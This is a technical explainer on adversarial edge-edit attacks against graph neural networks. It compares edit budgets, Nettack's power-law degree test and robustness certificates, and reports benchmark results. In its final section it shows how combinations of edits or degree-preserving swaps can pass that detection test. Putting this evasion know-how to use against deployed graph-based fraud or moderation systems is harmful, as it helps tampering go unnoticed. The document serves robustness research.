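# How adversarial edge edits against graph neural networks are constrained: edit budgets, distribution tests and measures of stealthiness

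## Graph neural networks and attacks that edit edges

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Papers linked by citations, people linked by friendships and bank accounts linked by transfers all form graphs. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and bases its predictions on both the edges and the data attached to each node. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly shown that adding or removing a few edges can make GNNs predict wrongly. An attacker free to redraw the whole graph could obtain almost any prediction, so every study limits which altered graphs the attacker may use, and the choice of limit strongly affects how fragile the models appear.

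### From edges to predictions

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with N nodes is an N × N table whose entry for nodes u and v is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. An edge edit inserts or deletes one edge. If the edges have no direction, A is symmetric and each edit flips two entries. A second table, X, holds the node features, one row per node. In Cora, a citation network used in most of this literature, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citation links, and each row of X records which of 1,433 words a paper contains.

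Node classification means predicting a class for every node when only a few nodes come with labels. On Cora the classes are seven subject areas. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, about 5 per cent of the nodes. The other papers, with their words and links, were present during training; only their labels were missing. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual object of attack. Each of its layers computes

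$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where H⁽⁰⁾ is the feature table X, Ã is A with an added link from each node to itself, D̃ is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of Ã, W is a table of weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a single node v the formula amounts to a weighted sum of v's own row and the rows of its neighbours. A neighbour u enters with weight 1/√((d_v+1)(d_u+1)), where d, the degree, is a node's number of neighbours. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so the prediction for a node depends on everything up to two edges away.

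A toy calculation shows how one new edge can change a node's class. It omits W and σ, gives each node a single number, and assigns positive sums to class one and negative sums to class two. Node v has the number 0.2, and its only neighbour has 0.4 and no other neighbours. The layer gives v the value (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, which puts it in class one. An attacker then links v to a node w that has the number −1 and had one neighbour before. The numbers of v and w are now each weighted by 1/3 and the old neighbour's by 1/√6, so the sum is 0.07 + 0.16 − 0.33 = −0.10, and v moves to class two. If v had started with twenty neighbours like the first one, the new edge would hardly have changed its sum.

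Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tested six published attacks on nodes that the model had classified correctly. With one edge edit per target, the attacks made a GCN misclassify between 26 and 32 per cent of the chosen Cora nodes. A simple baseline that selects edits from degrees and features, without using a model, caused 13 per cent to be misclassified. The targets included the ten nodes that the model had classified correctly by the smallest margins, so these rates do not apply to Cora as a whole. Nodes with the most neighbours were misclassified less often, at rates of 5 to 28 per cent with no defence in place.

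### Kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the graph after the model has trained on the clean version, and the model then makes predictions on the edited graph. In a poisoning attack, the attacker edits the graph before the model trains on it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented the first study of attacks on graphs with node features and introduced the Nettack algorithm. They considered poisoning more realistic for node classification because the nodes under attack are already part of the training process.

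Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning does more damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, argued that poisoning usually works poorly because retraining weakens the effect of the edits. Ngo and colleagues found that poisoning did more damage to undefended models. With one edit, Nettack's misclassification rate, averaged over three datasets and four models, was 27.76 per cent under evasion and 32.48 per cent under poisoning.

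A targeted attack aims at one chosen node or a small set of them, while an untargeted (or global) attack tries to lower accuracy across the graph. In computer vision, as Chen and colleagues point out, "targeted" means that the attacker wants one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. Nettack is targeted in the graph sense. Its best-known untargeted counterpart is Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019). Metattack repeatedly estimates how each possible edit would change the model's loss after training, then makes the most harmful edit.

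An attacker can change the prediction for a target node without editing the target itself, because the prediction also depends on nearby nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls, and require every edited edge to have at least one attacker node as an endpoint. The target is the only attacker node in a direct attack. An influencer attack uses only other nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the classification of an account he does not control. Against a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, such edits can affect the target only if they fall within two steps of it. Under poisoning, they can also affect the target by changing the weights learned in retraining.

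Attackers seldom have the real model, but they can train a surrogate on the data available to them, compute the edits that harm it, and rely on the same edits harming the real model. Nettack's surrogate is a two-layer GCN with σ removed, which reduces the model to softmax(Â²XW), where Â is the normalised matrix D̃^(−1/2)ÃD̃^(−1/2) and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This simplification lets the algorithm update its scores after each trial edit without redoing the whole multiplication.

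### The attack as a constrained problem

One formula covers most of these variants. In slightly simplified notation, Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, define the attack as

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{v\in T}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_v,\;y_v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

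Here G is the original graph, Ĝ the edited one, T the set of nodes under attack, y_v the correct label of node v, and f the model with weights θ. The loss 𝓛 grows as the model's output moves further from the correct label. Setting G′ = G gives evasion, while setting G′ = Ĝ gives poisoning, which is harder to solve because every candidate graph requires retraining the model. The attacker also usually lacks the true labels of the nodes in T. Zügner and Günnemann get around this by maximising the loss on the labelled nodes or by using labels that their own model predicts for the rest.

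The perturbation set Φ(G) contains all the edited graphs that the constraint allows. Even a tight constraint leaves a very large set. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and an edit can add or remove an edge between any of them, so two edits already allow about 6.7 trillion combinations. Attack algorithms therefore search greedily or follow approximate gradients, and a failed attack does not prove that Φ(G) contains no harmful graph. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which a model is robust at a node if its prediction there stays the same on every graph in Φ(G). Robustness therefore depends on Φ(G), and a model that is robust for a small set may not be robust for a larger one.

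### Why nobody can simply look

The idea of an adversarial example comes largely from image classification, where a slightly altered picture typically looks the same to a person as the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe how researchers formalized this by capping the size of the change to the pixels and treating the cap as a proxy for human perception. The proxy is rough, but anyone can check it by comparing the two pictures, and can also see whether a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

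Zügner and colleagues give two reasons why this fails for graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so no change can be arbitrarily small, and a large graph is not suited to visual inspection. A drawing of Cora has more than 5,000 tangled lines whose arrangement depends on the drawing software, and nobody could tell a paper's subject from it. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that whether two graphs "look similar" may be vague and subjective, and conclude that numerical measures must replace visual inspection.

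### Cost, observers and correct labels

An edit budget might represent what an attacker has the resources and ability to change. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of bank fraud, where an attacker might simulate fake transactions, which are edges, but would find it harder to change a feature such as a user's age. Some edge edits are also harder than others. Chen and colleagues mention an online shop where the attacker can add edges by buying more items but cannot delete the purchase records. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) questions whether real adversaries can rewrite arbitrary edges as freely as many attacks assume.

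A constraint may instead describe what an observer would fail to notice. Researchers call this property stealthiness, unnoticeability or imperceptibility, but it means little without a specified observer. A platform that has kept an earlier edge list can compare it with the current one and find every edit, though it must still tell forged changes from ordinary ones. Someone who has only the edited graph can only check whether it resembles a natural one. Gilmer and colleagues draw a similar distinction for images and audio, between a change that must be indistinguishable from a given starting point and an input that must merely seem non-suspicious. Jo and colleagues note that attackers who check their work with a noticeability measure are assuming that the defender uses the same measure.

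Finally, a constraint may be meant to keep the correct label unchanged. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's links to one field with links to another and the model changes its answer, the new answer may be correct for the edited graph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that most studies implicitly assume that every graph in the perturbation set preserves the target's correct label.

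A constraint can easily serve one of these purposes without serving another. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The match has to stay watchable, but nobody minds visible cropping. On a social network, an attacker may be able to buy a thousand followers cheaply, though the purchase would be obvious. The same attacker may be unable to delete a friendship between two people they don't know, even though the deletion might go unnoticed.

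Papers nonetheless often conflate limits on an attacker's resources with measures of stealth. Zügner and Günnemann present their budget, a cap on the number of edits, as part of what an attack needs to "remain undiscovered", although such a cap looks like a limit on resources. Sun and colleagues require the distance between the original and the edited graph to stay below a "distance/cost budget", using one threshold for both purposes. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) combines a budget with a test on the degree distribution (how often each number of neighbours occurs) and concludes that the attack remains undetectable. At best, that holds for an observer who checks only the number of edits and the degree distribution.

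*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses a bound to argue more explicitly that small edits are stealthy. Its attack edits both edges and the texts attached to nodes. The resulting change in homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, is at most a constant times the share of edited edges, plus a term for the edited text. The bound covers only homophily, and its strength depends on constants that vary with the graph.

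Jo and colleagues define the attack problem more carefully, with a budget Δ and a separate limit δ on a noticeability score that compares the edited graph with the original. Their definition still has no condition on the correct label.

The edit count is sometimes a reasonable stand-in for these properties. A handful of edits around a node with hundreds of neighbours are probably easy to make and hard to spot, and they probably leave the node's correct label unchanged. The count is much less reliable for a node with two neighbours, because two deletions remove all the information its connections provided.

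### A six-node example

Constraints are easier to compare on a graph small enough to check by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to class one and form a triangle, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 belong to class two and form another. The edge 3–4 joins the triangles, so the graph has seven edges: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. The attacker can choose among three changes.

| Edit | Deleted edges | Inserted edges | Resulting graph |
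|---|---|---|---|
| B (bridge) | 3–4 | none | two separate triangles |
| T (triangle edge) | 1–2 | none | nodes 1 and 2 hang from node 3; the other triangle is intact |
| S (swap) | 1–2 and 5–6 | 1–5 and 2–6 | two squares, 1–3–4–5 and 2–3–4–6, that share the edge 3–4 |

Edit S removes one edge from each triangle and reconnects the four endpoints across the classes. Each edit starts from the original graph and leaves the node features unchanged.

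## Limits on the number of edited edges

The most common constraint is a cap on how many edges the attacker may edit. A global budget Δ limits the edits in the whole graph, while a local budget Δ_v limits the edits that touch node v. In a direct attack on a single node, the two coincide because every edit touches the target. They differ when the attacker targets many nodes at once, and most problems with edit budgets arise in that case.

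### Global, local and relative budgets

With A for the original adjacency matrix and A′ for the edited one, the two limits are

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{u}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta_v\ \text{ for every node } v$$

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) defines the perturbation set by either condition or both. Each edit uses one unit of local budget at each endpoint, so local budgets cap the total number of edits at half their sum. That cap can be very loose. If every node of Cora may take part in one edit, the attacker can make 1,354 edits, equal to about a quarter of the number of edges in the graph.

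Studies of untargeted attacks often set the global budget Δ to an attack rate γ times the number of edges, rounded down. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives 5 per cent as the usual ceiling on γ. A local budget can also be relative, such as half the node's degree. This allows one edit at a node with two neighbours and fifty at a node with a hundred, whereas a fixed local budget of five allows up to five at either.

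### What counts as one edit

Liu and colleagues count changed entries of the adjacency matrix A. Each edge edit changes two entries, so they set the limit at 2Δ. Ngo and colleagues count each pair of nodes once and set the limit at Δ, and they also count any changed feature entry toward it. For edge edits, the two conventions allow the same graphs, but mixing them up doubles or halves the number of edges the attacker can edit.

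Papers do not always make clear whether a budget counts edges or entries in the adjacency matrix, where each undirected edge appears twice. Gosch and colleagues put 5 per cent of the edges of Cora-ML, a citation graph related to Cora, at 798 changes, and give a mean degree of 5.68. Cora-ML usually has about 2,800 nodes, and the figures fit that size only if the 798 changes are matrix entries, equivalent to 399 edge edits. The total number of edges can also vary between papers. Cora's 5,429 citation links make 5,278 undirected edges, because some pairs of papers cite each other, while Ngo and colleagues list 5,069. A 5 per cent budget allows 263 edits if the total is 5,278 and 253 if it is 5,069.

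Some studies price edges unequally. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) describe the attack on a node v by a vector s, with s_u = 1 if the attacker changes the link between v and u, and a vector c of costs. They impose two conditions:

$$\sum_u s_u\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_u c_u s_u\le C$$

If every change costs one unit, only the smaller of B and C matters. A prohibitive cost can rule out an edit, such as deleting a purchase that a shop has on record. Choosing the best edits under such costs is a kind of knapsack problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Wang and colleagues therefore let each s_u take any value between 0 and 1, improve these values by querying the model, and then set the B largest to 1. As printed, the algorithm enforces the count in this last step but does not check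 the total cost, so the final attack could exceed C.

A budget can also count rewirings instead of single edits. A rewiring moves one end of an edge by deleting u–v and inserting u–w, which would otherwise count as two edits. The survey by Sun and colleagues lists several attacks that use rewiring as their basic step, and a larger group that adds and deletes edges freely. Ten rewirings make twenty edits, but they give the attacker less freedom than twenty edits of any kind, because every insertion comes with a deletion at the same node and the number of edges stays fixed.

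The six-node graph shows how much depends on the unit.

| Edit | Edge edits | Share of the seven edges | Most edits at one node | Largest ratio of edits to degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (bridge) | 1 | 14% | 1 | 1/3 |
| T (triangle edge) | 1 | 14% | 1 | 1/2 |
| S (swap) | 4 | 57% | 2 | 1 |

B and T have the same plain edit count, although B cuts the graph in two and T leaves it connected. The ratio of edits to degree separates them, but it ranks T as the larger change because nodes 1 and 2 have fewer neighbours than nodes 3 and 4. S counts as four edits or two rewirings (1–2 becomes 1–5, and 5–6 becomes 2–6). B and T cannot be rewirings because they change the number of edges. A 5 per cent attack rate would forbid all three.

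### What five edits can do on Cora

Cora has 2,708 nodes, with 3.9 neighbours each on average. Even a budget of five edits at one node allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ different graphs, because the attacker can choose from 2,707 possible partners. A global budget of 5 per cent allows 263 edits, and the number of possible graphs then has about 1,200 digits.

The effect of five edge edits on a node depends mostly on how many neighbours it had. Suppose a model averages a node's own number with those of its neighbours and assigns the node to class one if the average is positive. Node v and all its neighbours have the number +1, and the attacker can link v to nodes with −1. If v has two neighbours, the attacker can delete both and insert three new ones, which lowers the average from 1 to (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. If v has a hundred neighbours, the attacker's best option is to insert five new ones, which only lowers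 the average to (101 − 5)/106 = 0.91.

In this toy model every edit lowers the sum by one, whether it removes a +1 or adds a −1. The sum starts at d + 1 for a node with d neighbours, so the node leaves class one after d + 1 edits: three for the first node and 101 for the second. This rule is only rough, because a real GCN weights neighbours by their degrees and real neighbours do not all belong to the same class. But it suggests why a fixed budget can be more than enough to change one node's class and far too small to change another's.

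### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues provides the largest body of evidence on small budgets. It tests the six published attacks and the simple baseline on four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones, using six graphs. Of its 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were used to tune the models, because earlier studies had often attacked models with fixed settings. The other 98,960 measured the attacks. For each of the smaller graphs, the researchers drew five random splits into training, validation and test nodes, with three runs on each split.

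Each run attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, one at a time, and restored the graph after each attack. Ten had the most neighbours, ten the fewest, ten the largest margins (the lead of the correct class over the runner-up), ten the smallest margins, and ten were chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of these nodes that an undefended GCN misclassified on Cora when the edits were made after training.

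| Attack | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 46.1 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| L¹D-RND (baseline) | 13.2 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 32.1 |

FGA picks edits by the gradient of the surrogate's loss, GOttack narrows the search by the structural position of the candidate nodes, and SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target. The four methods differ by at most five points, with standard deviations of about three to eight, so their ranking means little here. It is clearer that later edits flip fewer targets than early ones. Nettack's first edit flips about 30 per cent of the targets, its second another 20 per cent, and its fifth less than 2 per cent.

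The baseline, L¹D-RND, chooses with equal probability whether each edit adds or removes an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose features, added to those of its surroundings, have the largest total size. Five such edits do roughly as much damage as one edit chosen by Nettack. Against defended models, this gap often disappears. On the three citation graphs, the baseline had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 defended settings under evasion and in 18 of 45 under poisoning. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the defences are designed for optimized attacks and work less well against crude ones. They did not test attacks tailored to each defence, so an attacker who knew the defence could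 probably achieve higher misclassification rates.

The same budget also has different effects on different kinds of graph. Besides citation networks, the benchmark includes two networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. With one edit, the average misclassification rate on undefended models was 34 per cent on the Wikipedia networks and 28 per cent on the citation networks. With five edits, it was 47 per cent on the Wikipedia networks and 52 per cent on the citation networks. Nettack was the best attack on the citation networks by average rank. On one of the Wikipedia networks, however, it flipped under 2 per cent of the targets with a single edit against a GCN, while another attack, PR-BCD, flipped 70 per cent.

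Targets with more neighbours are generally harder to flip, as in the toy calculation. Ngo and colleagues found that three strong attacks on four undefended models flipped, on average, 88 per cent of Cora targets with one neighbour, 61 per cent of those with five and 6 per cent of those with fourteen. The decline is not smooth, and the rate for twelve neighbours is 47 per cent, with a standard deviation almost as large.

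A study's choice of targets can therefore change its main result even when the attack and budget stay the same. Most earlier studies followed the Nettack paper and chose ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and twenty at random, so few of their targets had high degree. Selecting targets by degree as well lowered the attacks' misclassification rates by 9.8 per cent on average. For PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed, a larger citation graph, the difference at a budget of three was 26.3 per cent. Tuning the attacked model raised some results and lowered others, by about 5 per cent on average and by up to 19 per cent.

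### Unequal edits behind equal counts

Critics of edit budgets can object that counting edits doesn't measure how visible each edit is, how hard it is for the attacker to make, or how much harm it does. An observer who has only the edited graph, but knows that most papers in a field have a handful of links, may well be suspicious of a paper whose links all lead elsewhere. A budget can weight each edge by how hard it is to edit, but only if somebody knows the weights, and a researcher working on the Cora citation graph has no obvious way to estimate how hard a citation is to forge.

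There is better evidence on how much harm a given number of edits does. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked nodes one by one and recorded how many edits each needed. Most changed class after a few fake edges. The researchers conclude that an attacker with a global budget should not spread it over the whole graph. Their own attack first drops nodes that the model has probably misclassified already, then nodes with many neighbours, then nodes with large margins, and uses the budget on the rest. They also measured how much of the budget existing attacks use to add edges at the most fragile nodes, those that fall to a single fake neighbour, and found that this allocation could be improved. A global budget of 263 can therefore do different amounts of damage, even on one graph and against one model.

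The most serious objection is that a small global budget can still allow large changes around individual nodes. Replacing all the neighbours of a Cora node that has four takes eight edits, four deletions and four insertions, so a 5 per cent budget is enough to do this to 32 such nodes. Alternatively, the attacker can use 263 insertions to give 526 nodes, nearly a fifth of the graph, one false neighbour each. Gosch and colleagues observe that earlier work on adversarial training (training a model on attacked graphs to harden it) often let the attacker edit at least a hundred times as many edges as the average node has. If their Cora-ML figure does count matrix entries, the ratio there is about 70 rather than 140, but either is enough to rewrite many neighbourhoods. When all of a node's neighbours have been replaced, it is no longer clear that its original label is correct.

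### Why researchers keep the count

A limit on the number of edits still has practical advantages. An attack algorithm can enforce it by stopping after Δ edits, without recomputing any statistic, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its wide use to how little computation this takes. The limit requires no assumption about what a natural graph looks like, and it means the same thing on a citation network as on a network of bank transfers. Two papers that report results at Δ = 3 at least allow their attackers the same number of edits. The benchmark shows that this does little to make results comparable when the targets and the tuning of the models differ, though those differences would distort results under any other constraint too.

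Edit budgets are also used in robustness certificates, which are proofs that no graph in the perturbation set changes the prediction at a given node. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certify models that compute class scores for each node from its features and then average these scores across nodes with weights from personalized PageRank. For a target node t, the weight of node u is the share of time a random walker spends at u if it follows edges but jumps back to t with a fixed probability at each step. The attacker may switch on or off up to b_v of the designated "fragile" edges at each node v.

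The proof works by finding the attacker's best graph:

1. Start from any permitted choice of fragile edges.
2. Under this choice, compute for each node how much a walker starting there would add to the attacker's objective before jumping back.
3. At each node, select the b_v switches that help the attacker most.
4. Repeat until the choice stops changing.

With local budgets alone, the procedure always finds the worst permitted graph in polynomial time. If the correct class still leads on that graph, the prediction is provably robust; otherwise, the procedure has found a successful attack. This works because the edits selected at each node count only against that node's budget. A global budget makes the selections depend on one another, and the problem becomes NP-hard in general. In that case, Bojchevski and Günnemann solve a relaxed version, which may fail to certify a robust node but will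 not certify a vulnerable one.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) adapts the procedure to edits that each count toward the budget by an arbitrary amount, and derives guarantees under both local and global budgets. All these results hold only for models whose predictions depend linearly on PageRank weights, a narrower class than the GNNs in the benchmark.

### Local limits as a repair

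A local budget at every node, alongside the global one, limits how much an attack can rewrite any single neighbourhood. With a local budget of two, a node with ten neighbours keeps at least eight of them, however large the global budget is. Attacks on single nodes had long used local limits, but Gosch and colleagues found no existing attack on many nodes at once that respected them. They introduced one called LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), which saves memory by searching random blocks of possible edges instead of the full table of node pairs.

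Gosch and colleagues used adversarial training to harden GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. On Cora-ML, they report a fourfold gain in robustness over standard training, measured by the accuracy lost under attack. They also changed the model and the way of testing it, so the gain cannot be attributed to the local limits alone.

The change in testing exposed a problem that no edit budget can fix. In most earlier work, the test nodes and their original edges were available during training, so a defender could store the clean graph and substitute it for whatever graph arrived later. This gives perfect robustness at any Δ without making better use of the edges. Gosch and colleagues found that a model can learn to do something similar during training. Given labels that an earlier model had predicted from the clean graph, and an attacker who could edit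 as many edges as the graph contained, GPRGNN kept almost the same accuracy on Cora under severe attack because it behaved like a model that ignores edges and remembers which features go with which label. They therefore kept the test nodes out of training in their main experiments. In a related case from the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, the defence GNNGuard deleted every edge of one Wikipedia network, and no attack changed the prediction for any target there at any budget.

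A study that limits edits per node must also choose the limit. A budget of one lets the attacker cut the only link of a node with a single neighbour, and a budget of two lets the attacker replace it. A budget relative to degree is stricter for such nodes, but its effect on nodes with the fewest neighbours depends on rounding. If the budget is half the degree, a node with one neighbour allows no edits when the study rounds down and can lose its only link when the study rounds up. Many of the most vulnerable nodes have only one neighbour.

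A limit on edits at the target node also does not cover every edge that affects its prediction. In a two-layer GCN, the edges of the target's neighbours matter too, and each neighbour has its own limit. If every node may take part in one edit and the target has two neighbours, an attacker can add one false edge to the target and one to each neighbour, each to a different node. All three edits can affect the target's prediction, and all are within the local limits.

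Finally, neither kind of budget accounts for the overall shape of the edited graph. Five insertions that turn five isolated pairs of nodes into longer chains use as much of the budget as five that attach new neighbours to a hub, although the two sets change the degree distribution differently.

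## Nettack's test for an unchanged degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues doubted that a cap on edits would keep an attack hidden, especially one that needs many edits. They therefore also required Nettack to keep the edited graph's degree distribution close to the original's, reasoning that networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. Zügner and Günnemann adopted this condition for Metattack and added a rule that no node may lose its last edge.

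### How the test works

In many networks, most nodes have a few neighbours and a few nodes have very many. A power law describes this pattern with a single exponent α, making the share of nodes with d neighbours proportional to d^(−α). With α = 2, nodes with twenty neighbours are a quarter as common as nodes with ten, and a larger α means fewer nodes with very many neighbours. Nettack uses a test from *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015), which compares the hypothesis that two samples come from the same power law with the hypothesis that each has its own exponent. Nettack applies the test to the degrees of the original and the edited graph as follows, with natural logarithms throughout.

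1. Choose a minimum degree d_min and drop every node below it. The Nettack paper leaves the value open. GreatX, a software library that includes the test, sets it to 2, so nodes with a single neighbour do not count. Call the number of remaining nodes n.
2. Compute S, the sum of log(d_i/(d_min − ½)) over the remaining nodes, and estimate the exponent as α ≈ 1 + n/S. Do this for the original graph, for the edited graph and for the two lists of degrees pooled together.
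3. For each of the three lists, compute the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted curve accounts for the degrees: ℓ = n log(α − 1) − n log(d_min − ½) − αS.
4. Compute the test statistic Λ = 2[ℓ(original) + ℓ(edited) − ℓ(pooled)].
5. Admit the edited graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

The log-likelihood in step 3 is the one that fits the estimate in step 2; the formula that Zügner and colleagues printed differs from it. Substituting the estimate of α into ℓ makes most terms cancel. With the subscript 0 for the original graph and 1 for the edited one,

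$$\Lambda=2\left[n_0\log\frac{n_0}{S_0}+n_1\log\frac{n_1}{S_1}-(n_0+n_1)\log\frac{n_0+n_1}{S_0+S_1}\right]$$

The statistic therefore depends only on each graph's n and S. It is zero if the average S/n is the same in both graphs and positive otherwise. If n stays the same and S changes by a small fraction ε, Λ is approximately nε²/2.

In the six-node graph, nodes 3 and 4 have three neighbours and the others have two. Cutting the bridge (B) leaves every node with two neighbours and gives Λ ≈ 0.44. Deleting a triangle edge (T) puts nodes 1 and 2 below the minimum degree and gives Λ ≈ 0.05. The swap (S) changes no degrees, so Λ = 0. Six nodes are far too few for the statistical theory behind the cutoff, but the ranking by Λ reverses the ranking by edit count, since S is the largest change by edit count and the only one of the three that passes the test.

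### Why the cutoff is so low

If two large, independent samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a Λ at least as large as the one observed. Analysts usually conclude that two samples differ when p is below 0.05, which here means a Λ above 3.84. With this threshold, they will wrongly conclude that the samples differ for one in twenty pairs that come from the same power law, which is called a type I error.

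Zügner and colleagues argue that a person looking for tampering would worry more about missing it (a type II error) than about raising a false alarm. They could not easily compute how often the test misses a manipulated graph, but a test with more false alarms generally misses fewer manipulated graphs. So they set the critical p-value at 0.95, which corresponds to a Λ of about 0.004. At this threshold, 95 per cent of pairs of degree sequences drawn from the same distribution would fail the test, and a change in degrees that passes it counts as unnoticeable. On their conference poster, they call this choice "very conservative" and say it allows them to detect small changes.

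### One check per candidate edge

Nettack edits one edge at a time and considers many candidates at each step. In a direct attack on Cora-ML, the target has 2,809 possible edges. Each edit changes the degrees of only two nodes, so recomputing the degree statistics of the whole graph for every candidate would be wasteful.

The algorithm instead stores the number of counted nodes and the sum of their log degrees. For each candidate edge, it subtracts the old log degrees of the two endpoints and adds the new ones. For example, a new edge between two nodes with four neighbours each raises the sum by 2 log(5/4), or about 0.45. If an endpoint crosses the minimum degree, the algorithm also adds it to the count or removes it. It can compute the new α, the likelihoods and Λ from these two numbers alone, so the time per candidate does not grow with the size of the graph.

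Nettack then scores the candidates that pass, makes the most harmful edit and repeats the procedure. It compares each candidate graph with the original rather than with the graph from the previous step, so many small changes cannot add up to a difference larger than the cutoff allows.

### An error in the printed likelihood

The 2018 conference paper gives the log-likelihood as

$$\ell = n\log\alpha + n\,\alpha\log d_{\min} + (\alpha+1)\sum_i\log d_i$$

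The last plus sign must be wrong, because high degrees are less likely under a power law and should therefore lower the likelihood. Zügner and colleagues replaced it with a minus sign in an erratum on the paper's web page. They dated the correction, which also covers their code, to December 2021. The erratum has (α − 1) where the paper has (α + 1).

Changing the sign does not fully repair the formula. With a minus sign and (α + 1), it is the log-likelihood of a power law with exponent α + 1 that starts at d_min. The estimate in step 2, however, is for a power law with exponent α that starts at d_min − ½. For example, if the estimate is 2, the formula computes the likelihood for an exponent of 3. The test statistic is therefore not a true likelihood ratio, and the χ² distribution does not strictly apply to it. Replacing α with α − 1 and d_min with d_min − ½ gives the version in step 3.

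Both errors affect which graphs pass the test. GreatX has two versions of the test, one for each of two numerical libraries. One version has the minus sign and the other still has the plus sign, but both keep the mismatched exponent. In a graph with n = S = 1,000 and a minimum degree of 2, the attacker can add six edges between different nodes of degree 4 under the consistent formula, five under the version with the minus sign and three under the version with the plus sign. The wrong sign still gives Λ = 0 for identical degrees and a positive value when S/n changes, so a user would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

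With a minimum degree of 2, the plus sign always makes the test stricter than the minus sign does. If the 2018 experiments used the uncorrected code, Nettack probably succeeded under a tighter limit than its designers intended.

### What the cutoff allows

The graph with n = S = 1,000 has an estimated exponent of 2, and the geometric mean of its counted degrees is about 4. Nettack's cutoff of Λ = 0.004 corresponds to a change in S of about 2.8, or 0.28 per cent. Each new edge between two nodes of degree 4 adds 0.45 to S, so six such edges pass under the consistent formula and seven fail. With the usual cutoff of 3.84, about 200 would pass.

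The limit applies only to the average S/n, so an attacker can make more edits than it seems to allow by choosing ones whose effects on the average cancel. For example, an edge between two nodes of degree 4 raises the average. Linking a node of degree 4 to a node with one neighbour lowers it by slightly more, because the second node's degree rises to 2, the minimum included in the count. The table gives the results for several sets of edits, each applied to the original graph and calculated with the consistent formula.

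| Edits | Edge edits | Λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edges between different nodes of degree 4 | 6 | 0.0036 | passes |
| The same with one more edge | 7 | 0.0049 | fails |
| One node goes from 2 neighbours to 33; of the new ones, 23 had degree 4 and 8 had degree 1 | 31 | 0.0025 | passes |
| 110 new edges between nodes of degree 4, and 100 from other nodes of degree 4 to nodes of degree 1 | 210 | 0.00001 | passes |
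| Any number of degree-preserving swaps | 4 per swap | 0 | passes |

The set of 210 edits gives a fifth neighbour to 320 nodes that had four. The change would be obvious in a bar chart of the degrees, yet Λ is hundreds of times smaller than for six edges of the same kind. The node that goes from two neighbours to 33 would stand out to anyone who looked at it, but it contributes only the logarithm of its degree to S, as one of a thousand terms.

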